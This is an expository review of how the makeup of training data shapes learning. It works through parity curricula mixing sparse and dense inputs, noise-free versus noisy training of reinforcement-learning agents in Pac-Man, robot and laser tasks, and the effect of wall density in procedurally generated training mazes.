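In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) call an input sparse if it has few −1s and dense if about half its bits are −1. A +1 leaves the product unchanged, so the −1s are what interact, somewhat like obstacles in a room. Each bit is independently −1 with probability (1 − m)/2, where *m* is the bit's mean. A 100-bit input therefore has ten −1s on average at m = 0.8 and fifty at m = 0.

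Sparse inputs help because they can isolate the effect of a single switch. If the lamp is off when every switch is down, and a snapshot shows one switch up and the lamp on, that switch must be one of the six. When half the switches are up at random, each of the six is up equally often with the lamp on and with the lamp off, because whether raising it turns the lamp on or off depends on the other five.

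### Where the signal comes from

Gradient training needs some early hint about which bits matter. The simplest hint is the covariance between a single bit and the label:

Cov(x<sub>j</sub>, y) = E[x<sub>j</sub>y] − E[x<sub>j</sub>] · E[y]

E means the average over inputs. The bits are independent, so the average of a product of different bits is the product of their averages. So E[y] = m<sup>k</sup>, and the last term is m · m<sup>k</sup> = m<sup>k+1</sup> for every bit.

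The first term differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. A relevant bit already appears in the label, and its square is 1, so multiplying the label by it removes it. The remaining product has k − 1 bits and averages m<sup>k−1</sup>. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit adds a new factor, which gives k + 1 bits and an average of m<sup>k+1</sup>. The covariances are therefore

relevant bit: m<sup>k−1</sup> − m<sup>k+1</sup>

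irrelevant bit: m<sup>k+1</sup> − m<sup>k+1</sup> = 0

For six relevant bits, the signal at different densities is:

| Mean *m* | −1s per 100 bits | Signal for k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.023 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.118 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At m = 0.8, for instance, the signal is 0.328 − 0.210 = 0.118. It disappears at m = 0, where the relevant bits look exactly like the irrelevant ones, and at the other extreme, where every input is the same row of +1s. The signal peaks when about 8 in 100 bits are −1, and making the inputs sparser than that weakens it.

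The dense inputs contain enough information to recover the rule. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can do it from roughly *d* of them if the labels contain no errors. The difficulty is specific to methods that learn from averages, such as gradient training. More frequent feedback wouldn't remove it. An agent rewarded for guessing a dense parity correctly would earn the reward half the time, but no single bit would predict which guesses earn it. In Huang and colleagues' theory, lucky guesses on long problems are uninformative in a similar way.

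Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi analyse a network whose first-layer weights start at zero. They train it with a *covariance loss*, an error measure that makes the expected change in each weight proportional to the covariance above. On sparse inputs, the weights on the relevant bits grow and the others stay near zero. With the more common hinge loss, the weights on irrelevant bits would grow too, but more slowly, in proportion to m<sup>k+1</sup> rather than m<sup>k−1</sup>.

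### One sparse input in a hundred

Suppose now that only a share ρ of the training inputs is sparse, and that they are shuffled in among dense ones. All the averages in the calculation are zero for dense inputs, so each average over the mixture is ρ times its sparse value:

relevant bit: ρm<sup>k−1</sup> − ρ²m<sup>k+1</sup>

irrelevant bit: ρm<sup>k+1</sup> − ρ²m<sup>k+1</sup>

With ρ = 0.01, k = 6 and m = 0.8, the covariance of a relevant bit falls from 0.118 to about 0.0033. The covariance of an irrelevant bit rises from zero to about 0.0021, because sparse inputs tend to have both more +1 bits and more +1 labels than dense inputs. The gap that identifies the relevant bits shrinks to 0.0012, a hundredth of its earlier size.

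Random variation easily hides a gap that small. The error in an average over *n* examples is around 1/√*n*, so detecting a signal of 0.118 takes on the order of 70 sparse inputs, while detecting one of 0.0012 takes 700,000 shuffled inputs. But 7,000 shuffled inputs would contain about 70 sparse ones, which we could find by counting −1s. By this rough calculation, selecting the sparse inputs first reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a hundred.

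### What the theorems prove

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi compare two ways of training on the same data. Standard training draws every batch from the shuffled mixture, while their curriculum trains only on sparse inputs at first and then on the whole mixture. They prove that the curriculum works under one set of conditions and that standard training fails under another. In the table, "about" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and δ is any positive number.

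| | Sparse inputs first | Shuffled throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse share | at most about d<sup>−1/2</sup> | at most about d<sup>−3−δ</sup> |
| Network | two layers, size about d | any fully connected network of size about d |
| Noise added to each update | about 1/d | about 1/d |
| Training steps | about d | about d |
| Accuracy | as close to 100% as desired | 50% plus a term that shrinks like d<sup>−δ</sup> |

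When the sparse share is below d<sup>−3−δ</sup>, both results apply. A network trained with the curriculum learns the parity, while the same network trained for the same number of steps without it does little better than guessing.

The failure result comes from a general limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (T · P · A / τ) · √(1/C(d,k) + c<sub>k</sub>ρ²m<sup>4k</sup> + 1/B)

T is the number of steps, P the size of the network, A the cap on each gradient, τ the noise level and B the batch size. C(d,k) counts the possible sets of *k* relevant bits, and c<sub>k</sub> is a constant that depends on *k*. The middle term under the root represents the help from sparse inputs, which shrinks with their share. The factor in front of the root is about d³ under the conditions in the table, so that help becomes negligible only when the share is below d<sup>−3</sup>. The batch size must also be at least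 about 1/ρ². The paper states the result for six or more relevant bits, but with exactly six, the first term under the root cancels the d³ and leaves a constant, so the limit seems to be informative only for seven or more.

For 100 bits, d<sup>−3</sup> is a share of only one in a million, while d<sup>−1/2</sup> is one in ten. The mixture with 1 per cent sparse inputs is therefore well outside the range the failure theorem covers, even though its signal is a hundred times weaker.

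The failure result relies on random noise in every update to mask the weak signal, and no known technique proves a similar failure for ordinary gradient training without added noise. The curriculum result holds with or without noise, but only when the layers are trained one at a time. The first layer learns from sparse inputs which bits are relevant, and the second then learns from the whole mixture how to combine them. A version of this result for the hinge loss needs very large batches and learning rates that grow without limit.

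The theorems cover the number of training steps but not the number of examples someone must search through to find the sparse ones. If only one input in a million is sparse, the curriculum needs a very large pool. However, sorting 10 million inputs of 100 bits took under a second on average in the paper's experiments.

Accuracy in both theorems is measured on fresh inputs from the mixture, not from the dense distribution alone. The difference is negligible when sparse inputs are this rare. If they make up 1 per cent of the mixture, a network that is right on 95 per cent of the mixture must be right on at least 94.9 per cent of the dense inputs. The curriculum also trains on dense inputs in its second phase, so this is not zero-shot transfer from sparse to dense.

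### Less idealised networks

In their experiments, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi dropped most of the theorems' simplifications. They trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers together, without adding noise, to compute the product of five out of 100 input bits. Sparse inputs had m = 0.98, or an average of one −1 per input, and made up between 0.01 and 50 per cent of the training mixture. In the curriculum runs, the network trained on sparse inputs until its loss fell below 0.01, then on the full mixture. Each experiment used ten random seeds.

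With training sets of 10,000 to a million examples, the curriculum needed fewer examples than standard training to reach near-perfect accuracy at some shares of sparse inputs. Its advantage was largest when sparse inputs made up 1 per cent of the examples. When they were rarer, standard training needed about a million examples, which was also enough to learn a five-bit parity from dense inputs alone.

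The experimenters also drew fresh inputs for every batch, to count training steps separately from examples. Training with the curriculum then took about the same number of steps whatever the share of sparse inputs, while standard training took more steps as that share fell. At large shares the curriculum helped little or not at all, and at 50 per cent it was harmful. Perhaps the sparse-only phase wastes steps when ordinary batches already contain plenty of sparse inputs.

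The curriculum's advantage over standard training grew with the number of relevant bits. At a 1 per cent share, standard training needed more examples to learn longer parities, while 100,000 examples were enough for the curriculum to learn every parity tested. The advantage also appeared with a very wide two-layer network and, more weakly, with a transformer.

It was less dependable when the label was a sum of two products. The curriculum helped with

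x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>x<sub>5</sub> + ½ · x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>x<sub>5</sub>x<sub>6</sub>

where the longer product contains the shorter one. When the second product instead combined six entirely different bits, the curriculum helped the network learn the five-bit part but not the rest. It hardly helped with a sum of a two-bit and a six-bit product, probably because two-bit products are easy to learn anyway and the sparse phase did little for the longer one.

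### A half-sparse mixture needs no schedule

If shuffling fails because it dilutes the sparse inputs, a mixture with enough of them should work without any schedule. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues tested this in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026) on a much harder parity, the product of 25 bits out of 50. They trained the same two-layer network on dense inputs, on sparse inputs with one −1 on average, and on an unordered half-and-half mixture of the two. Each run lasted a million steps with batches of 64 fresh examples.

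Only the network trained on an equal mixture of sparse and dense inputs learned to classify dense inputs. The networks trained on only dense or only sparse inputs failed, although all three had the same number of training steps and examples. These results are in effect the dense column of a cross-density table. Mixing halves the signal from 0.029 to 0.015, a far smaller loss than the hundredfold dilution at a 1 per cent share. The mixture also did better when the experimenters flipped 2 or 5 per cent of the labels.

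Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the overall training distribution is the essential factor, not the order. That fits their half-and-half mixture and the earlier finding that ordering was useless or harmful when the share of sparse inputs was large. It doesn't hold for every mixture, since ordering made a considerable difference when only 1 per cent of inputs were sparse.

They also prove that a specialised algorithm can efficiently learn any parity from a half-and-half mixture of this kind, even with label errors, and then classify inputs from any test distribution. Their proof for gradient descent covers only a modified version of it. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows more generally that some families of functions are learnable from one training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same, even if the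 learning method can be adapted to the training distribution.

### Why sparse inputs alone fail

A network trained only on sparse inputs can learn a simpler rule that gives the right answers on those inputs. For example, suppose the target is the product of two bits that are never both −1 in training. The sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 then matches the product on every training input. But when both bits are −1, the product is +1 and the sum is −3, which has the wrong sign.

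In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023), a transformer trained on this example learned a function very close to the sum. The paper proves more generally that if training inputs contain at most *r* −1s, exactly one function built from products of at most *r* bits fits all of them. For a parity of *k* > *r* bits, that function's average squared error over all inputs is greater than C(*k*−1, *r*)². With six relevant bits and at most two −1s in training, the error is above 10² = 100, while always guessing zero gives an error of 1.

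This matters only if networks tend to learn the simpler function. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues prove that some simplified models do, and they observed the same tendency in transformers. They also trained an ordinary network on the product of 15 bits, limiting the number of −1s in its training inputs. As they lowered the limit from 15 to 6, the network relied less on the full product and more on products of fewer bits.

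An agent trained among isolated obstacles could make the same kind of mistake, learning to handle each obstacle separately and failing when two together require a different route. This depends on whether its training environments ever contain such pairs, so a sparse distribution that occasionally produces a cluster may be safer than one that never does.

### When a mixture does the work of a curriculum

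*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can learn another kind of task, chains of look-ups, from an unordered mixture just as it would from a curriculum. In the paper's example, the model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day John plays. To answer, it must have learned in training that a quarterback plays football.

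The formal task, *k-fold composition*, uses *N* items and 2*k* permutations, each of which maps every item to another or to itself. The input supplies *k* permutations, σ<sub>1</sub> to σ<sub>k</sub>, and a starting item *x*. The other *k*, π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>k</sub>, are hidden and stay the same in every example. The correct answer is

σ<sub>k</sub>(π<sub>k</sub>( … σ<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>(x)) … ))

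Here, chain length corresponds to density. As with parities, a partial solution to a long chain is uncorrelated with the final answer. Wang and colleagues prove that methods learning from approximate averages over *k*-fold examples alone need either exponentially many queries in *k* or exponentially fine precision. This suggests that gradient training needs exponential running time or exponentially many examples, although about *Nk* examples contain enough information.

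Adding shorter chains removes the barrier. The proof uses a transformer with log<sub>2</sub>k + 1 layers and chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to *k*. About k<sup>4</sup>N<sup>6</sup> training sequences are enough, whether the model trains on the lengths one at a time or on all of them at every step.

When the training data mix chains of all lengths, the structure of the network creates an implicit curriculum. The first layer learns the hidden permutations, which solves chains of length 1. The second joins two chains of length 1 into one of length 2, the third joins two of length 2 into one of length 4, and so on. Until a layer has learned its part, its output is a uniform average that carries no information, so the layer above receives essentially no gradient. For k = 8, four successive updates therefore train the four layers in order, even though the training data stay the same.

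Shuffling does no harm here mainly because easy examples make up a large share of the training data. Every length has equal weight, so the shortest chains are a fifth of the examples for k = 16 and an eleventh for k = 1,024. By contrast, the failure theorem for parities covers mixtures in which, with 100 bits, fewer than one input in a million is sparse. The model also has a separate output layer for each chain length, which helps keep long chains from interfering while it learns the short ones. Finally, each length is only double the previous one. Huang and colleagues found such moderate steps helpful in reinforcement learning, where training on long problems alone gave vanishing gradients.

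The proof assumes that *k* is a power of two and that part of each layer already has the right structure, but the model must still learn the hidden permutations. In an experiment, a more standard transformer learned the length-4 task when trained on 100,000 examples split evenly between chains of length 1, 2 and 4, while a transformer trained only on length-4 chains did not.

This is also supervised learning. The theorem's guarantee covers every possible input of each length in the mixture, but like Huang and colleagues' theory, it doesn't extend to chains longer than those in the mixture.

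Making a task learnable can even worsen out-of-distribution generalisation. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to solve multi-step problems while writing out fewer and fewer of the steps. The usual method starts with complete worked solutions and gradually deletes steps, but they found that a single mixture of short and long solutions may be enough. When they used gradual deletion on 25-step problems, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as the models learned to skip more steps.

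## Can training in a simpler environment beat training in the test environment?

The parity networks needed dense inputs as well as sparse ones, but Bono and colleagues tested agents that never trained in the test environment. They found that a *clean-trained* agent, which practises in a noise-free version of a game, can score higher in the noisy version than a *noise-trained* agent that practised there. They call this the *Indoor-Training Effect*, after a tennis player who learns the strokes in a calm hall and then plays better on a windy court. Bono's 2022 master's thesis, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported an early version of the result.

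### How the agents trained

The researchers wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, so that a program could list every possible state. In Pac-Man, a state records the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts, the food and the walls. According to the main text, the agent earns 20 points per food pellet and 500 for finishing, and loses 1 point per step and 200 if a ghost catches it. (The appendix gives slightly different values.)

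Most of the agents were *tabular*. Instead of a neural network, a tabular agent has a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates the future reward from taking that action. After each move, the Q-learning algorithm adjusts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

*r* is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α was 0.05, and γ, which sets the weight of future rewards, was 0.9. The second algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. The researchers combined each algorithm with two exploration methods. The ε-greedy method picks a random action with a small probability, and the Boltzmann method picks actions with higher Q-values more often.

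Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, with 10 test episodes after every 10 of training. The published curves average 500 agents.

### How the noise changes a game

The noise alters the game's *transition function*, which gives the probability of each possible next state. If state *j* normally follows with probability p<sub>j</sub>, its new probability is

(|S| · p<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>j</sub>) / (|S| + Σ δ)

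where |S| is the number of states. Each δ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise).

Suppose an action in a toy game with four states leads to A or B with probability 0.5 each and never to C or D. If the draws for A, B, C and D are 0.3, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.1, their sum is 0.6. The new probability of C is (4 × 0 + 0.6) / (4 + 0.6) ≈ 0.13, so a move that used to be impossible now happens about 13 per cent of the time. But the formula gives D a probability of −0.1 / 4.6 ≈ −0.02, and a probability can't be negative.

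About half of all impossible moves get a negative draw, and the paper doesn't specify how the program handles negative values. The choice affects how noisy the games are. If the program sets negative values to zero, then in a game with many states about 4 per cent of moves become impossible jumps at low noise and 17 per cent at high noise. If it drops the minus signs instead, the figures are about 7 and 29 per cent.

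In Pac-Man, the jumps made ghosts teleport to random squares, according to MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*. The paper describes the noise as freshly drawn before each game. If "game" means episode, the noise-trained agent faced different jumps each time and could not learn any particular set.

### How often clean training won

On one Pac-Man grid, the agent trained without noise outperformed the one trained with noise at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration methods. The gap lasted until the end of training. Training without noise also did better in the main experiments on two other Pac-Man grids, and it matched or beat noisy training in Pong and Breakout.

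The paper plots the gains as learning curves but doesn't tabulate their sizes. The gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per curve, even a very small gain can reach that level of significance.

The number of successes is also unclear. The abstract refers to 60 variations (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout), but the main text claims only "several cases" and gives no tally of wins and losses. Judging by the totals, only 36 of the 60 seem to have injected noise. The others include unaltered games, in which the two agents would have had identical training.

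In some cases, the clean-trained agent did worse than the agent trained in the test environment, as on a Pac-Man grid called v2 with ghosts that move at random. Yet in the longer version of the paper, a clean-trained agent using SARSA and ε-greedy exploration did better on the same grid with the same kind of ghost. The result may therefore depend on how the agent learns as well as on the game.

In the supplement, Bono and colleagues extend the Pac-Man tests to DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. They trained 50 agents for 10,000 episodes each and describe the results as consistent with their other findings. In their discussion, however, they leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning.

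### Changed ghosts and paddles

Injected noise produces strange games, so the researchers also changed the opponents' behaviour. In Pac-Man, some ghosts tended to follow the player and others teleported with a set probability. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against those ghosts. This held on both grids in the main comparison.

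In Pong, the opponent's paddle either moved at random or tended to follow the ball. Training against one kind of paddle gave better results against the other, by a smaller margin. Bono and colleagues write in the text that the agent trained against the random paddle and faced the following one, but they reverse this in the figure caption. A paddle that follows the ball is presumably harder to beat, so if the caption is right, harder training helped in an easier game. The Pong result can't count as evidence for simpler training until someone resolves this discrepancy.

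### Do the agents explore the same situations?

Bono and colleagues propose that clean training wins when both agents explore much the same parts of the game. To measure this, they list every combination of state and action that at least one of the agents tried. The *divergence* is the percentage that only one of them tried:

D = P<sub>L</sub> + P<sub>G</sub>

P<sub>L</sub> is the share that only the noise-trained agent tried, and P<sub>G</sub> is the share that only the clean-trained agent tried. In both Pac-Man and Pong, average divergence was higher in the games where noisy training gave better results.

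This makes sense for a tabular agent, because its table has a separate entry for every state, and practice in one state doesn't directly affect its estimates for another. If a teleporting ghost creates a situation that never arises in the clean game, an agent trained in that game has no useful entry for it. MIT News compares this to a tennis player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

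As printed, a second analysis in the same paper conflicts with the first. It correlates divergence with the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's reward. If exploring different situations hurts clean training, the correlation should be negative, but the paper reports positive values of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The researchers may have subtracted the rewards in the opposite order from the one they state.

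The measure also doesn't show which agent tried combinations that the other missed. Suppose the agents share 80 per cent of the combinations. D is 20 whether the noise-trained agent alone tried the rest, in which case the clean-trained agent may have missed something important, or the clean-trained agent alone tried them, in which case it missed nothing. The experimenters also did not control exploration, so the same feature of a game could cause both the divergence and the difference in reward. They could test the explanation by starting clean training episodes in the states that only noise-trained agents reach. If the explanation is right, clean training should then start to win in the games where it lost.

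Similar exploration can at most explain why clean training does no harm. For it to win, noise must also make learning worse.

### Is this a learning failure?

If an agent does worse in the game it trained on than an agent trained in a simpler one, it has not found the best policy for that game, as with dense mazes. It is still unclear whether more training would have closed the gap.

The experiment's settings suggest how noise could do lasting damage. Suppose two actions are equally good, with Q-values of 0, and after one of them a ghost teleports onto Pac-Man. The 200-point penalty lowers that action's value by 0.05 × 200 = 10 points. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions in proportion to e<sup>Q/τ</sup>, where the paper sets the temperature τ to 1.5. The agent will then choose the unlucky action only about once in 800 tries, so it has little chance to discover its mistake. Bad luck occurs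 in the clean game too, because its ghosts move at random, but teleporting ghosts add deaths that no action could have prevented.

At the same time, this type of noise may barely change the best strategy. Suppose a share ε of all moves end in a random state, whatever the agent does. The value of an action is then

(1 − ε) · (its value when the move goes normally) + ε · (the average value of a random state)

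The second part is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The noise only makes distant rewards count for less, because a jump may happen before the agent reaches them. With γ = 0.9 and jumps on 17 per cent of moves, the best strategy is the same as in a noise-free game with γ ≈ 0.75. The injected noise only roughly fits this description, but if the fit is close enough, the agent trained without noise was learning nearly the right strategy from much better data.

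The noise-trained agent may still have been undertrained, even though its scores had levelled off by 1,000 episodes. With a constant learning rate, Q-values keep shifting after every lucky or unlucky event, so scores can level off below the best possible. A fairer test would use much longer training with a gradually decreasing learning rate, and would match the number of steps instead of episodes, since teleporting ghosts may end episodes early and leave the noise-trained agent with less practice.

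Direct training can fail in other small games when noise is strong. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several algorithms on Frozen-Lake, a grid game with a slippery surface. Halfway through training, the experimenters introduced noise that sometimes pushed the agent sideways. When it did so on three-quarters of moves, all the algorithms struggled to converge.

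An agent can earn low rewards during noisy training and still learn well. In *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial test environments, transition noise of only 0.02 clearly reduced training rewards, but separate evaluation runs still showed good learning. The noise may even have helped one algorithm, A3C, by making it explore more.

### Noise that is worth practising with

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison on simulated robots, and training with noise often gave better results. In their most detailed experiment, they used PPO to train a two-legged robot to walk, with 12 policies per condition and 20 test episodes per policy.

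The experiments covered four kinds of disturbance. Observation noise corrupts what the robot senses, and action noise corrupts its motor commands. Environment noise changes physical conditions, such as wind, at every step, while a domain shift changes them once per episode. Noisy training used a noise level of 0.2, and the table shows average returns in tests at 0.2 and 0.4.

| Disturbance | Clean-trained, 0.2 | Noise-trained, 0.2 | Clean-trained, 0.4 | Noise-trained, 0.4 |
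|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2,522 | 3,036 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action | 2,096 | 3,044 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Environment | 3,134 | 3,225 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Domain shift | 3,229 | 2,985 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with observation or action noise clearly helped, even when the test noise was stronger than the training noise. It made little difference in noise-free tests, where training with and without noise both gave returns of about 3,600 to 3,700. For environment noise and domain shifts, the differences were small compared with the variation between policies.

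This pattern fits the idea that training with noise is worthwhile when the noise requires a different strategy. For example, a robot with unreliable legs might need a more cautious gait, whereas small gusts that vary from step to step may largely cancel out. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The walking robot also shows that an agent can learn well despite low training rewards. Its average return during training was 1,424 with observation noise and 3,129 without, yet the robot trained with noise did better in the noisy tests.

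Training with observation noise appears to have caused a real learning failure on other robots, including one that balances two linked poles on a moving cart. Zhao and colleagues scored each policy by adding up its returns across a range of test noise levels. In tests with observation noise, the policies trained without noise scored 923 and those trained with it scored 161. The noise-trained policies also did far worse in tests with the other three disturbances. Zhao and colleagues warn that noise, especially in the observations, can make learning fail on some tasks. The same level of noise had helped a different robot, which was also trained for 4 million steps.

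### Transfer between easy and hard laser control

An experiment on laser control led its authors to recommend harder training. Abuduweili and Liu (2022), in *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated a system that combines laser pulses into a single stronger pulse. The agent adjusts the delays between pulses so that they overlap, while vibration and temperature changes disturb them. The simulator has three modes:

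| Mode | Starting point | Average noise |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | near the best setting | constant |
| Medium | random | constant |
| Hard | random | drifts over time |

Policies trained in hard mode also worked well in medium and easy modes, but those trained in an easier mode performed worse in a harder one. Abduweili and Liu conclude that training with more noise and uncertainty can be more useful.

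The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because some of the drop may come from the harder test itself, as in the rows of a cross-density table. When trained and tested in the same mode, the best algorithms reached about 96 per cent of the maximum pulse energy in easy mode but only 85 per cent in hard mode. The written results don't include figures comparing easy-trained and hard-trained policies in hard mode. Easy and hard modes differ in both starting points and noise, so only a transfer from medium to hard mode isolates the effect of drifting noise.

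Still, the 85 per cent result shows that direct training in hard mode had largely succeeded, so simpler training had less room to improve on it than in a task where direct training fails, such as balancing two poles with noisy sensors.

### Why noise is a poor substitute for density

Noise and density can both make an environment harder. Noise makes the result of an action less predictable but can leave the layout unchanged, so an agent trained in a clean game may already know almost the right strategy for the noisy one. Extra walls or obstacles change the layout and with it the best route, and an agent trained in an empty room has never had to find a way around a cluster of pillars.

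Noise and dense mazes also hinder learning in different ways. Noise makes the agent's experience less reliable, but the agent can often overcome this by averaging over more attempts. In a dense maze, every action may have a predictable result, but the agent might never reach the exit, leaving it with no successful attempts to average.

Density is also easier than noise to overcome with skill. A good enough agent can avoid every fixed pillar if there is a free path, but no agent can avoid a ghost that teleports onto its square. Better training can therefore improve a low score in a dense room more than the same score in a very noisy game.

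The Pac-Man experiments could have come closer to testing density, since their three grids differ in size, walls and food. But a tabular agent can't use what it learned on one grid in another, because its table has entries only for the states of the grid where it trained. Testing transfer between layouts requires a policy that takes the layout as input and can respond sensibly to walls in new places.

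## How does the number of walls in training mazes affect transfer?

Agents that see the walls around them can transfer between layouts, unlike the tabular Pac-Man agents. In maze experiments from 2021 to 2023, agents trained on random mazes with few walls handled open rooms well but often failed in winding mazes, and training with more walls helped. Starting in empty rooms did no harm as long as later mazes had more walls.

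### The standard test

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a 15 by 15 grid. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 squares for wall blocks, the agent and the goal. The agent observes only its own direction and a 7 by 7 patch in front of it, so its network includes a memory. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward of 1 − T/250 for reaching the goal after *T* steps, and zero if it doesn't get there within 250 steps.

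Before each episode, a generator places blocks one at a time up to a *block budget*, then places the agent and the goal. A block placed on an occupied square has no effect, so a maze can have fewer walls than its budget. With random placement, a budget of 25 gives about 23 walls on average (roughly 14 per cent of the inner squares), and a budget of 50 gives about 43 (roughly 26 per cent).

The tests use mazes that random placement would almost never produce. Labyrinth is a spiral, and Maze has branching corridors with dead ends, so the agent must backtrack. SixteenRooms is a set of connected rooms, and LargeCorridor hides the goal at the end of one of several corridors. For PerfectMaze, a program generates a new maze for each attempt. The tests differ from the training mazes in structure as well as density. A 15 by 15 maze with corridors one square wide and a single route between any two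 squares needs 72 inner blocks, well above either budget.

### How each method chooses its mazes

Domain randomisation places everything at random. The other methods look for mazes with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the agent's own:

regret = V(best policy) − V(agent)

An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy can solve it. The best possible return is usually unknown, so each method has to estimate regret.

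- PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains two agents and a teacher network that places the blocks. The teacher's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's, and experimenters test the first agent.
- Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random mazes, stores up to 4,000 with high estimated regret and replays them in half of the episodes. Its estimate here is the highest return the agent has ever earned in a maze minus the return its network predicts. A variant, robust PLR, uses new mazes only to estimate regret and learns only from replayed ones.
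- ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) also replays mazes, but then makes small random changes to them, such as adding or removing blocks. It stores the edited mazes that have high regret.

Regret is a better guide than the agent's failure rate for choosing training mazes. Jiang's thesis describes a teacher trained only to minimise the agent's return. It soon produced unsolvable mazes with only a few blocks, since two are enough to seal off an agent in a corner.

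### Twenty-five blocks or fifty

The main experiments used a budget of 25 blocks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten training runs per method. All figures except those in the last column are after 250 million steps.

| Test maze | Random | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Labyrinth2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
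| LargeCorridor | 70 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Maze2 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| PerfectMaze | 30 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| SixteenRooms | 90 | 70 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

(The paper labels these numbers as returns, while the thesis labels them as success rates. Success rates fit better, because a return that rounds to 1.0 would require reaching the goal within 12 steps.)

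Random sparse mazes prepared the agent well for rooms and corridors but not for backtracking. Robust PLR did much better in Maze with the same budget, so an agent can learn the necessary skills from sparse mazes if an algorithm picks the right mazes. The mazes PLR selected were more complex than the average random maze, and their solution routes grew longer during training. REPAIRED, a combination of PAIRED and replay, averaged about 40 per cent, which was twice PAIRED's average and the same as random placement's.

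Raising the budget to 50 walls removed most of these differences. After 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods had nearly perfect success rates in most of the test mazes. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where these methods performed about equally well. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that 50-block training was too easy a setting for comparing the methods, so they made the more challenging 25-block setting their main experiment. For transfer to these mazes, then, the sparser training distribution was harder to learn from. The denser one did not require careful selection of training mazes, and random placement also took the least computing time, about 40 hours for 250 million steps, compared with 100 for PLR and 160 for PAIRED.

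### Do the extra training steps explain the gain?

The near-perfect 50-block results came after twice as many training steps as most of the 25-block results, so longer training could account for part of the improvement. Robust PLR can be compared at the same number of steps, 500 million. With 25 blocks, it solved 70 per cent of attempts in Labyrinth and SixteenRooms2 and 50 per cent in Maze2. With 50 blocks, success was nearly perfect in most mazes, including at least some of these three.

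That comparison favours denser training, but it is inexact because the 50-block results are medians over ten runs, while the 25-block results are means. If six of ten runs solved a maze every time and four never did, the median would be 100 per cent and the mean would be 60 per cent.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which introduced ACCEL, used random mazes with wall budgets spread evenly between 0 and 60 and trained all agents for 20,000 network updates. Each update used 256 steps from each of 32 parallel copies of the environment, so the agent trained on random mazes took about 164 million steps. Robust PLR took 327 million because it also takes steps in mazes it doesn't learn from.

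Seven test mazes appear in both sets of results under the same or nearly the same names. These are my averages of the published success rates on those seven:

| Training | Steps (millions) | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 25 blocks | 250 | 39% |
| Random, 0–60 blocks | 164 | 56% |
| Robust PLR, 25 blocks | 250 | 63% |
| Robust PLR, 0–60 blocks | 327 | 67% |
| Robust PLR, 25 blocks | 500 | 71% |

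With random placement, the wider range of wall budgets did better despite a third fewer training steps. Its average budget was 30, not much above 25, so the gain probably came from the minority of much denser mazes. The gain was concentrated in the winding mazes, with success rising from 0 to 43 per cent in Maze and from 0 to 49 per cent in Maze2. Success was slightly lower in LargeCorridor and SixteenRooms.

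Robust PLR gained little or nothing from the wider range after accounting for the number of steps. It may already have found the most instructive mazes within the 25-block limit. These comparisons combine separate experiments with five and ten runs per method, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 0 and 43 per cent is hard to dismiss.

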